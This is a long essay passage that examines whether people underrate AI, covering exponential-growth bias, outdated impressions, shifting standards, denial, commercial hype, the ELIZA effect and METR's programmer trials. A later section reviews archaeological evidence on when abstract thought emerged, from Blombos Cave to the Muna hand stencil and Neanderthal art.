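Yields also reflect only the effects traders expect AI to have, not how capable they expect it to become. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth if it happened. If every bond trader agreed with them, the 30-year yield would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, far too little to notice.

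## Reasons people might underrate AI, and the replies

If investors or forecasters expect too little of AI, there ought to be some reason why so many people err in the same direction. Writers who think AI is underrated usually look for the reason in psychology. Put together, their arguments have five premises:

1. People flatten exponential trends, so they expect steady additions where growth keeps multiplying.
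2. People judge AI by old or free systems.
3. People raise the standard for intelligence once machines meet it.
4. People deny what threatens their standing.
5. People compare AI with ordinary technologies, which leads them to rule out rare upheavals.

Even if all five reasons are true, people underrate AI overall only if nothing leads them to overrate it by as much. Commercial hype might do that, and so might the human habit of assuming that fluent text comes from a mind.

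### Premise 1: People flatten exponential trends

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked them to guess the value for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. Nine out of ten participants guessed less than half of that.

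A follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarises the 1975 results in a simple model. If a series grows as

y = e^(bx),

it multiplies by e^b at every step. People continue it as if it multiplied by only about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example, b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400 for 1979. As the follow-up's title indicates, a longer series didn't help. Turning the series upside down did, for instance by giving the land per person instead of the people per square mile. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers extrapolated them correctly.

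The legal scholar Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers have cited it for decades without checking. Caution is warranted partly because small misreadings compound. Someone who thought the index grew by a factor of 2.36 a year instead of 2.72 would also end up at half the correct value after five years.

Later experiments found the same bias with other methods. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves, though less so if they knew more mathematics or saw a logarithmic scale. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*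 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 46% on average, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, who were paid for accuracy, also strongly overestimated how accurate their estimates had been.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people make this mistake about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example", but it assumes the bias applies without measuring it. The best direct evidence is probably Todd's admission that thinking in percentage points made his own forecasts too low.

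The bias may also be weaker for people who follow AI closely. *Intuition and exponential growth* gave some participants an epidemic's daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. Among those told that cases grew 26% a day, 90% gave answers that were too low, and the group's median answer was 15,000 when the correct one was about a million. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, 67% were too low and the median was 256,000. METR reports its time horizons as doubling times and plots them on a logarithmic scale, so its readers see the trend in the two formats that reduce the error most.

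The main reply to this premise is that trends can bend. Many exponential trends turn out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises at an increasing rate and then levels off near a ceiling. Suppose that one quantity doubles every year from a start of 1, while another follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 40:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
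| 2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 30.7 |

After three years, measurement error could easily hide the difference, but four years later one is four times the other. In the LessWrong discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one side defends the exponential as the simplest model of the near future. The other replies that everybody knows the exponential will eventually fail, and adds that it doesn't indicate when.

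A forecaster who predicts slower than exponential growth may therefore be allowing for a ceiling rather than misunderstanding exponentials. That was reasonable, but so far it has mostly made forecasts of AI capabilities too low. Misjudging when growth will slow is a different mistake from the one Wagenaar and Sagaria studied, and a better graph won't correct it.

### Premise 2: People judge AI by old or free systems

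AI systems change fast enough that a year-old impression can be badly out of date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a doubling time of seven months for AI capabilities. By that measure, someone who last tried a chatbot a year ago is thinking of a system less than a third as capable as today's. Some critics have not tried one at all. Mounk quotes an essay in *The New Yorker* in which Jia Tolentino calls AI "frankly gross" and then admits she has never used ChatGPT.

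Most people who use chatbots have not used the best version. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan used the company's reasoning models on a given day. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI's were much better at mathematics and programming than its other models.

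But AI experts, who work with the latest systems, also forecast too little progress in the recent tournaments and surveys, although they did better than other groups, so unfamiliarity is probably not the main problem. Regular use shows people what a system can do today, which is only part of what a forecaster needs to know. Regular users can misjudge even that, as METR found when it timed programmers at work.

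Cheap systems may be the right ones to look at when measuring AI's economic effects. If a company gives its staff a basic chatbot, that chatbot, not the model with the top score on a mathematics benchmark, will determine how much more they produce. A clerk who is unimpressed by the chatbot may know little about the most advanced AI and still be a good judge of how AI is affecting that office.

### Premise 3: People raise the standard once machines meet it

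Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's observation that when a machine acquires an ability people thought uniquely human, they reclassify that ability as mechanical. People saw chess as a sign of thought until the computer Deep Blue won. In the Turing test, proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, but the news attracted little attention.

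Rosenberg's main argument concerns denial, but he makes a similar complaint about creativity in a guest article for VentureBeat. Some critics say true creativity requires inner motivation. He finds this circular because it defines creativity by how it feels to people rather than by whether the work is original or useful. An illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator whether or not the generator has inner motivation.

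Raising the standard is sometimes the right response, though. Deep Blue's victory showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. The change is suspicious only when the critic gives no reason for it beyond the machine's success.

A standard announced in advance avoids this problem. In December 2023, the physicist Mark Srednicki posted such a standard in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He wanted an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, given only the basic facts the proof requires. Anyone can check a later system against this test, regardless of what Srednicki now thinks of AI.

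People can also lower the standard. OpenAI has claimed that the AGI era has begun, although its charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and nobody has shown that any system does this. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel has to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, evidently because both companies saw that OpenAI should not be the only judge.

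Forecasters can't change the standard afterwards when a forecast has an exact test, such as whether a system will score 90% on a named benchmark by December. So shifting standards may explain why the public is unimpressed by what AI has already done, but not why tournament forecasters expected lower scores than AI systems achieved.

### Premise 4: People deny what threatens their standing

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, wrote a VentureBeat article in late 2025, when commentators were calling AI a bubble and its output "slop". He argues that the public is in denial because it fears losing "cognitive supremacy", and he calls the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

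He cites surveys by two consulting firms as evidence that the bubble story is wrong. McKinsey found that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, and Deloitte found that 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025. Deloitte's figure doesn't support his claim, because investment also rises rapidly in a bubble. McKinsey's is compatible with either view, since 80% of organisations had yet to get tangible value.

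Rosenberg published another version of his argument in Big Think, and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) replied to it in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, in the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. She argues that the word "denialism" lets people dismiss opponents of AI as frightened or uninformed without answering them. She also notes that Rosenberg doesn't name the "pundits" and "influencers" he argues with. She writes that many critics know the technology well and are fighting it on purpose, through labour organising, teaching, journalism and campaigns against data centres.

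Bender is right about the logic. C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining why. Critics could just as easily accuse believers in transformative AI of denial. An engineer whose shares are worth millions if AI transforms the world has at least as strong a motive for self-deception as a novelist who fears for her trade. And if disagreement counts as a symptom of denial, no critic can provide evidence against the diagnosis.

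But her reply leaves the question of capability open. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, invited critics to design the hardest possible tests for AI, she declined, saying that it was not her job to test products for technology companies. Her focus on who is harmed and who holds power is legitimate, but someone could accept everything she says about harm and still think that most people underestimate what AI systems will be able to do.

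To test the premise fairly, researchers could check whether people whose status depends most on intellectual work forecast less AI progress than equally well-informed people with less to lose. Nobody seems to have done this. In the Ipsos survey, two-thirds of respondents expected AI to change their lives dramatically within five years. That fits poorly with mass denial, although people may say this to a pollster and then carry on as before. Mounk, for example, is convinced that AI is underhyped but admits that he finds it hard to act on that belief. Articles about AI in the magazine he edits also often get little response.

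### Mounk's three kinds of denial

Besides discussing motives, Mounk divides what he calls AI denialism into three claims and answers each one, so his essay is a better test of the case against the critics than Rosenberg's.

The first claim is that AI is incompetent. Mounk lists tasks that chatbots do well, such as translating, coding and summarising research papers, and concedes a few failures, such as inventing a quotation when they can't find the real one. This answers anyone who says that chatbots can do nothing useful. But he offers no measurements for his further claim that in most fields AI rivals "all but the most gifted humans". One of his examples is chess, which the general chatbots of 2025 played far worse than specialised programs, sometimes making illegal moves. The invented quotations also matter more than he allows. A journalist who can't tell which quotations are invented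 has to check them all, which takes up some of the time the chatbot saved.

The second claim is that a language model is only a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without understanding them. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote. One of Mounk's two answers is that if a machine does in seconds what took experts weeks, the world will change regardless of how the machine does it. This is convincing. A mathematical proof that survives checking, for example, is just as valid if a machine wrote it. How a system works still matters, though, for predicting where it will fail.

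Mounk also speculates that human thought may itself be largely pattern-matching. In the comments, an AI programmer objects that people learn little by rote beyond the alphabet and the times tables, and that AI researchers first took their inspiration from the brain and now describe the brain as if it resembled their software. Mounk's first answer doesn't depend on this speculation.

The third claim is that AI will have little economic impact. Mounk replies that people said the same about the internet after the dot-com crash of 2000, and that the hype "turned out to be fully justified", since the NASDAQ share index is four times higher than before the crash. But a fourfold rise over 25 years is only about 5.7% a year before dividends, and anyone who bought at the peak waited fifteen years to break even. The internet did transform the economy, but investors in early 2000 badly misjudged what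 it was worth and when.

His better reply is that large productivity gains require large changes in organisations, as they did with electric motors. He compares the rules and professional interests that hold back AI in medicine to a dam, and thinks it would be "foolish to predict that the dam can hold forever". That may be true, but he gives no date, so no outcome can refute it.

Mounk also rejects the argument that AI will create new jobs to replace the old because earlier machines always did. He suspects that economists who rely on it will end up like Thomas Malthus, whose theory that population growth keeps people poor described all of history up to his own time and then failed. Malthus's example shows that a long-standing pattern can break. But Mounk's claim that AI will break this one depends on the arrival of machines that outperform most people at most tasks, including physical ones,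 and his opponents doubt that such machines are coming soon.

### Premise 5: Ordinary technologies rule out rare upheavals

Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed based their AI forecasts on the record of electricity, cars and personal computers. Someone using this method will rarely predict a bigger change than those technologies brought, and so will underestimate AI if its effects are comparable to those of farming and industry.

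Scott Aaronson described a version of this mistake in his own thinking. In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, he had said that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson partly defends his younger self. Hardly any experts foresaw what larger neural networks would do, and Yudkowsky expected a different kind of breakthrough. Ray Kurzweil came closer, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson doubted they came from a sound method. In 2014 Aaronson did think that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet could make it far better, but he assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying it.

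Aaronson now thinks his error was to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He believed he was being "radically uncertain", but in practice he behaved as if nothing would happen. He had said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning he didn't know whether the wait for human-level AI would be closer to ten, a hundred or a thousand years. If he had spread his probability evenly over the ranges 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, he would have given human-level AI a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within a century, which would have been a reason to pay close attention.

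In the comments, the machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin says he missed the same development for a different reason. In 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood how machines learn, and their theory implied that no method could produce such progress in the foreseeable future. They trusted a theory too much, which is nearly the opposite of Aaronson's problem.

The reply to this premise is that most claims of upheaval fail. People who dismissed nuclear-powered cars or household robots were right, but they seldom write about it. Suppose that one in fifty technologies hailed as world-changing really is, and that the evidence for AI is ten times as likely to appear if the upheaval is real as if it is a false alarm. The odds then rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, the probability is about 67%. Both inputs are invented,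 but they illustrate that the disagreement is about the starting probability and the strength of the evidence. The record of failed claims justifies a low starting probability, but strong evidence should still raise it.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. In a lecture quoted by Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, he said, "Tell me how the world stays normal". On 17 October 2026, he told economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that AI would bring more change than they expected.

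Clark (2026) says in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that countries need more and more researchers to keep producing new ideas. He argues that AI could remove this limit because a company can make many copies of a capable system, while a human expert takes decades to train. He sees this beginning in mathematics, in the design of viruses and drugs, and in AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He concludes that the "singularity" has begun, meaning a period when AI drives science faster than people can easily follow.

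Clark also presented a scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) gives the present level as $30.77 trillion, so the economy would grow by 43% in about four years, or roughly 9% a year. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.3% a year up to 2029 even with rapid AI progress. According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), Clark admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish" and said it assumed the technology would keep improving.

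His evidence is much stronger for what AI can do than for what will follow. He says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But METR studied Anthropic and estimated in November that AI development there was moving about twice as fast as before. If both figures are right, almost ten times as much code went with only about twice the pace of development. Drug trials and power stations are likely to speed up less, because AI helps most with software.

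Sceptics can also answer Clark's challenge. The world could stay fairly normal as it has so far, with very capable systems, slow adoption and growth near 2%. That may stop being true, but his audience would not have been irrational to believe it.

### Commercial hype

Clark has an obvious interest in the matter, because Anthropic sells the technology he says people underrate. He acknowledges this, calling himself both a narrator of AI progress and an agent of it. In March 2025 he told *Politico* that people underrated the speed of AI progress. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, commented that he tends to ignore such statements because they often come from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy. He took Clark more seriously than most because of the quality of Clark's long-running newsletter.

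AI companies have several reasons to exaggerate. Investors pay for future growth, customers fear being left behind, and governments give more attention to a technology that sounds decisive. Warnings can also work as advertising, because saying that a product might threaten civilization implies that it is powerful.

News outlets add to the effect by dropping conditions. The full headline of the Asianet Newsable article about Clark's lecture describes AI as "Delivering A Nearly 50% Surge By 2030", but the article itself calls that figure an "extreme economic scenario". Someone who reads only the headline would mistake one of the least likely outcomes for a forecast.

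The critics have incentives too, though smaller ones. Bender's newsletter post advertises her book *The AI Con*, and a columnist can build a following by countering other people's excitement. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make either side's claims false. Hype can even lead people to underestimate AI, if they get so used to discounting company statements that they also ignore the accurate ones.

### Reading minds into fluent text

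In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. A user who typed that they were unhappy might get a question about how long they had felt that way. The program understood nothing, but people confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces suitable words became known as the ELIZA effect.

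Modern chatbots write far better than ELIZA did, so people are more tempted to overestimate them. People who write fluently and confidently about a subject usually know something about it. A lawyer who can draft a polished brief, for example, normally knows whether the cases in it exist. A language model can write the same brief with invented cases, so a reader who judges it like a lawyer will trust it too much.

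*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measured a related mistake. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then predicted what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had.

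This mistake can make people overrate or underrate AI. Someone who imagines a chatbot as a person will be surprised both when it fails at something easy and when it does something no person could. People can also use the ELIZA effect as an excuse to dismiss real progress. Aaronson recalls people ridiculing him for thinking that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was any different from ELIZA. They were right that fluent text can fool people, but AI had progressed since ELIZA was built in the 1960s.

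### Tests that differ from real work

Benchmarks can also make AI look more useful than it is. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects, like Naam, that many forecasts rely on METR's time horizons although the tasks often don't resemble ordinary programming. It says the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar leap in his essay *Situational Awareness* when he concludes that systems at the level of a "smart high-schooler" on some tasks will reach PhD level on all of them.

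METR has also tested AI in real work. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

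Before they began, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The sample was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from about 2% to nearly 40%. These programmers also knew their code unusually well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. But the trial showed that skilled people who used good AI systems every day could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. They overestimated AI, and surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may overstate the savings too.

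METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although the plausible range for both groups still included zero. METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

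People who quoted the 2025 result as proof that AI doesn't help programmers were soon relying on evidence about old systems, as premise 2 predicts. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed has held up better, because the follow-up doesn't contradict it.

### What a bias can and cannot prove

A list of biases can't show whether people underrate AI. People underrate it when they underestimate exponential growth, rely on outdated impressions or feel their pride is hurt, but hype, fluent text and benchmarks that are neater than real tasks lead them to overrate it. Nobody has measured how strong each influence is, so we can't work out their combined effect, and either side can reach the answer it wants by listing only the biases that suit it.

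Laboratory results are also hard to carry over to forecasting. Two experimental research programmes reached very different conclusions about human judgement, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. One found that people reason much like good intuitive statisticians. The other, led by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman from the 1970s, found a long list of systematic errors in people's reasoning. People misjudge a pollution index in a psychology experiment, but we can't infer from this how well a forecaster will do with a spreadsheet and a cash prize at stake.

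Once someone has measured a forecasting error, proposed biases can help explain it, because each would produce a different pattern of errors. If people underestimate exponential growth, their forecasts should be worse for fast-growing quantities and distant dates, and better when they see the trend expressed as a doubling time. If they judge AI by older systems, recent users should forecast better than equally educated non-users. If they are in denial, evidence should hardly change their minds. Steinhardt corrected his expectations for two benchmarks after a single surprise, which looks more like an honest mistake than denial, though he is only one forecaster.

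Most of the AI capability forecasts scored since 2021 were too low, so there is a measured error to explain. Long-range forecasts of transformative AI's economic effects can't be scored yet because the dates they cover haven't arrived. An economist who expects growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s may be underestimating exponential growth or may be right, and we can't use psychology to determine which.

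## The emergence of abstract thought

Calling generative AI the biggest leap since abstract thought assumes that abstract thought had a beginning we can date. Popular histories often put it about 70,000 years ago. Many archaeologists now doubt that there was a single moment, and some of the objects they argue about are hundreds of thousands of years older than that.

### What archaeologists look for

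Abstract thought means using categories and symbols, and thinking about things that are not present. If a psychologist asks how an orange and a banana are alike, someone who answers that both have peel is describing a visible feature, while someone who answers that both are fruit is using a category.

Archaeologists can't question the people they study, so they look for traces of symbols. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, whose definition the anthropologist Marc Kissel quotes, named abstract thinking as one of four marks of modern human behaviour, along with planning, innovativeness and symbolic behaviour. They defined symbolic behaviour as representing things and ideas "with arbitrary symbols, vocal or visual". The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained that a symbol is arbitrary because it has its meaning only by agreement, whereas a portrait resembles its subject and smoke is caused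 by fire. A wedding ring is a symbol in this sense, since nothing about gold suggests marriage.

Language depends on symbols, but people can use symbols without grammar. A necklace, for example, can show that someone belongs to a group. Stibbard-Hawkes notes in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* that children's understanding of symbols does not develop in step with their syntax. Tools are even weaker evidence. *The mystery of language evolution* argues that people could have made quite complex stone tools, controlled fire and buried their dead without modern minds.

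General intelligence is broader than abstract thought. Wynn and Coolidge (2021) observe that anthropologists who study the modern mind often look for planning, flexible problem-solving and reasoning by analogy. Psychologists call these executive functions and link them to the frontal lobes. Only some of them, such as analogy, clearly involve abstraction.

Surviving objects can be an unreliable guide to abstract thought. Ochre, a mineral that gives a red pigment, may be a sign of body painting and ritual, but it also works as an ingredient in glue and as an insect repellent. People with rich symbolic lives may also leave hardly any trace of them. Stibbard-Hawkes examined nearly complete records of the belongings of three recent African forager groups. These people were as modern as anyone, but few of their symbolic objects would have lasted, while their tools for preparing food and working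 materials were more likely to survive. The absence of beads at an old site is therefore poor evidence that its inhabitants couldn't think abstractly.

### The Trinil shell and Blombos Cave

| Find | Age in years | Likely maker |
|---|---|---|
| Engraved shell, Trinil, Java | 540,000–440,000 | *Homo erectus* |
| Ochre, Kenya | up to 295,000 | *Homo sapiens* or direct ancestors |
| Pierced shell beads, north Africa | at least 142,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
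| Eagle talons, perhaps pendants, Europe | up to 130,000 | Neanderthals |
| Engraved ochre, Blombos Cave, South Africa | about 80,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| Hand stencil, Muna Island, Indonesia | at least 67,800 | Probably *Homo sapiens* |
| Painted signs and hand stencils, Spain | at least 64,800 (disputed) | Neanderthals, if the date is right |
| Engraved deer bone, Germany | about 51,000 | Neanderthals |

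The Trinil shell is the most surprising object in the table because *Homo erectus* lived long before our species. Its age comes from a 2015 study. But it is an isolated find and could be one individual's idle scratching. Kissel mentions an engraved bone from Kozarnika that, if genuine, would be 1.4 million years old, about a million years older than the next known engraving. He thinks researchers should analyse such early finds more closely before accepting or rejecting them.

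Blombos Cave is more convincing because it contains several kinds of evidence. In *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall dates the cave's geometrically engraved plaques to about 80,000 years ago and notes that people in Africa were mixing ochre into pigments about 100,000 years ago.

Archaeologists disagree mostly about whether the cave's shell beads had a social meaning. Christopher Henshilwood and Benoît Dubreuil consider them symbols, partly because beads occur in several layers. They also argue that caring how one looks to others takes the same mental abilities as agreeing on what an object means. Wynn and Coolidge have suggested that the beads may instead have been a counting device. Even then, each bead would have stood for something else, so the people who used them would have been thinking abstractly.

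Kissel thinks repetition is the best sign of a shared convention. A single engraved piece may have meant something only to its maker, but many similar engravings on ostrich eggshells at one site suggest that people expected others to recognise the pattern.

### Cave art and the Neanderthals

The oldest known cave art, announced in January 2026, is a hand stencil on Muna, a small island off Sulawesi. Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026) reports that it is at least 67,800 years old. Someone made it by placing a hand against the cave wall and blowing pigment around it. According to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*, the stencil is 15,000 years older than the next-oldest art from Sulawesi. Researchers had studied the cave's other paintings for years but overlooked the stencil because it was so faint.

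Archaeology's *Mark of the Human* (2026) explains the dating method. The mineral crust that formed over the pigment contains a little uranium, which decays to thorium at a known rate. The ratio of the two gives the age of the crust, which is only a minimum age for the painting underneath. Hyperallergic's *This Handprint May Be the World's Oldest Rock Art* calls the stencil at least 1,100 years older than the Spanish art attributed to Neanderthals, but two minimum ages can't show which painting came first.

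Hand stencils are also debatable evidence of abstract thought. A stencil resembles a hand and was made with one, so in Peirce's terms it need not be a symbol. But some stencils from another site on Sulawesi have unnaturally narrow fingers, which suggests the artists wanted more than the outline of a hand.

The Spanish art matters because Neanderthals may have made it. In 2018, teams led by Dirk Hoffmann announced that some of the paintings were more than 64,000 years old and that ornaments from Spain were up to 115,000 years old. João Zilhão, one of the archaeologists involved, told a Brazilian newspaper that European sites from 300,000 to 40,000 years ago had yielded remains of over 500 Neanderthals and "zero" modern humans (reprinted in Correio do Estado's *Neandertais eram artistas; descoberta derruba última barreira com os seres humanos* (2018)). If the dates are right, the artists were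 almost certainly Neanderthals. Critics dispute the dates. Water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look older than it is, which is a known weakness of the dating method.

The evidence for abstract thought in Neanderthals includes carving as well as painting. Genetic Literacy Project's *Did Neanderthals create art?* (2024) describes a giant deer's toe bone carved with a chevron pattern, from a German cave where Neanderthals lived 51,000 years ago. Dirk Leder, who studied the bone, thinks modern humans reached the region too late to have influenced it. Silvia Bello of London's Natural History Museum is less sure, because the two groups had interbred more than 50,000 years ago and could have exchanged ideas (The Swaddle's *A 51,000‑Year‑Old Bone Carving Shows Neanderthals May Have Had ‘Artistic’ Skills*). She adds that learning an abstract idea from someone else takes considerable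 ability too.

Kissel found that Neanderthals at several sites removed feathers from birds, apparently choosing them by colour. He found no reports of this from African sites of the Middle Stone Age, the period from roughly 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. He suspects that if the pattern were reversed, archaeologists would cite the feathers as evidence that modern behaviour began in southern Africa.

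One explanation he considers is that the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans already had symbolic thought. Abstract thought would then be older than our species, since the two lines separated 700,000 to 400,000 years ago. He also considers it possible that each line developed the ability separately.

### A sudden change

Planer and Pain recall in *Expanding the causal menu* that most researchers long believed modern behaviour had appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Europe does show a rapid change, which Paul Mellars places at about 43,000 to 35,000 years ago. Caves in south-western Germany contain ivory figurines, ornaments and musical instruments from roughly that time.

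The archaeologist Richard Klein thinks that a genetic change in the brain about 50,000 years ago gave people fully developed language, and with it the ability to invent and to think in symbols. His main evidence is that undisputed art and ornaments appear only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised a similar story in *Sapiens*, where a "Cognitive Revolution" begins about 70,000 years ago. Stibbard-Hawkes criticises popular books of this kind for presenting a disputed theory as settled.

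Tattersall thinks the brain was ready for language when our species appeared, but that people began to use it in the modern way much later, so his version of a late change doesn't require a new gene at that date. This would explain why anatomically modern people lived for about 100,000 years before innovations began to build on one another. By his account, modern humans then spread out of Africa about 70,000 years ago and had displaced every other human species by about 40,000 years ago.

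Klein's date is hard to reconcile with the newer finds. The engravings at Blombos are about 30,000 years older than it. He can reply that geometric scratches and beads are ambiguous, but the hand stencil on Muna is less so, and it is at least 17,800 years older than his date. If modern humans made the stencil, their ancestors left Africa too early to inherit a mutation that arose there 50,000 years ago. Geneticists haven't identified a suitable mutation either. The best-known candidate was in FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, and later research has cast doubt on its role.

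A simpler explanation for the change in Europe is that modern humans arrived there from elsewhere. Their customs would appear suddenly even if they had taken a long time to develop. Mellars himself finds many of the same features in Africa by 70,000 to 80,000 years ago, and they appeared more gradually there.

### Slow and scattered change in Africa

McBrearty and Brooks made the main case against a sudden change in their 2000 article *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that archaeologists had paid too much attention to Europe. According to The Conversation's summary of their view, parts of the supposed revolution had appeared in Africa at various times between 280,000 and 50,000 years ago. Brooks and colleagues later found pigments and stone from distant sources at Olorgesailie in Kenya, which moved the evidence for some of these behaviours back to around 300,000 years ago.

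Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no revolution, but they don't find steady progress either. They compared evidence from across Africa and found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for different periods and often led to nothing further. They found no point when the whole "package" of modern behaviour arrived, and no link to a simple change in the brain.

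Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) give examples of traditions that disappeared in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*. At Varsche River in southern Africa, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, but both practices then disappeared. The Still Bay tradition, with its shell beads, red pigment and finely worked spearheads, lasted from about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. A later tradition in the region had ostrich-eggshell beads and small standard arrowheads instead. These disappearances are hard to explain in purely genetic terms, because a population can easily lose a custom or a craft but doesn't normally lose a useful mental ability within a few thousand years.

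Stibbard-Hawkes writes that most researchers have moved towards gradual or patchwork accounts over the past decade or so. They still disagree about how much the brain changed. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that evolved changes may have contributed, and that the new techniques may have been at the limit of what earlier humans could manage. *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings* says there is no consensus on when symbolic behaviour arose or in which of our ancestors.

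The evidence therefore doesn't support a single leap. I think abstract thought was very probably present in Africa by 100,000 years ago, since by then people had been making beads for tens of thousands of years. It may be several times older, but fewer objects support that, and they are more ambiguous.

### How an old ability could become visible

If people could think abstractly so early, we need another explanation for the later increase in art and inventions. The most popular one is cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* compares this to a ratchet, which turns forward but doesn't slip back. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but nobody has seen them develop tools of more than three parts in this way.

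Accumulated skills can be lost when the few people who know them die or leave. Suppose that a band of foragers has a 10% chance of losing a difficult skill this way in each generation. An isolated band then has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of keeping the skill for twenty generations, or about 500 years.

Now suppose that three such bands visit one another, and that any band which loses the skill relearns it from its neighbours by the next generation. The skill disappears only if all three lose it at once. If the losses are independent, this has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of happening in each generation. The skill then has a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of lasting twenty generations. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how equally able people could leave very different remains.

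Sterelny and Hiscock therefore think contact between groups mattered more than population density. Great apes live in closed groups, so crowding them together would mostly cause fights. Human foragers often move between bands and gather with their neighbours. Contact also gave people a reason to make lasting symbols. Members of a small, isolated band all know each other, but a stranger can't tell who you are without some visible sign.

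Inventions also made further inventions easier. Once people could make string, they could make nets, snares, bows and fitted clothing. Children in recent forager societies learn such skills largely by playing with adult equipment and watching adults work. They can spend years playing only if adults find enough food to support them, and Sterelny and Hiscock suspect that Neanderthals had less food to spare.

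Social learning may even have changed how people think. Reading is the clearest modern example, since nobody is born able to read but literate people do it without effort. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to imitate and to use language from their culture, much as they learn to read, though this is controversial.

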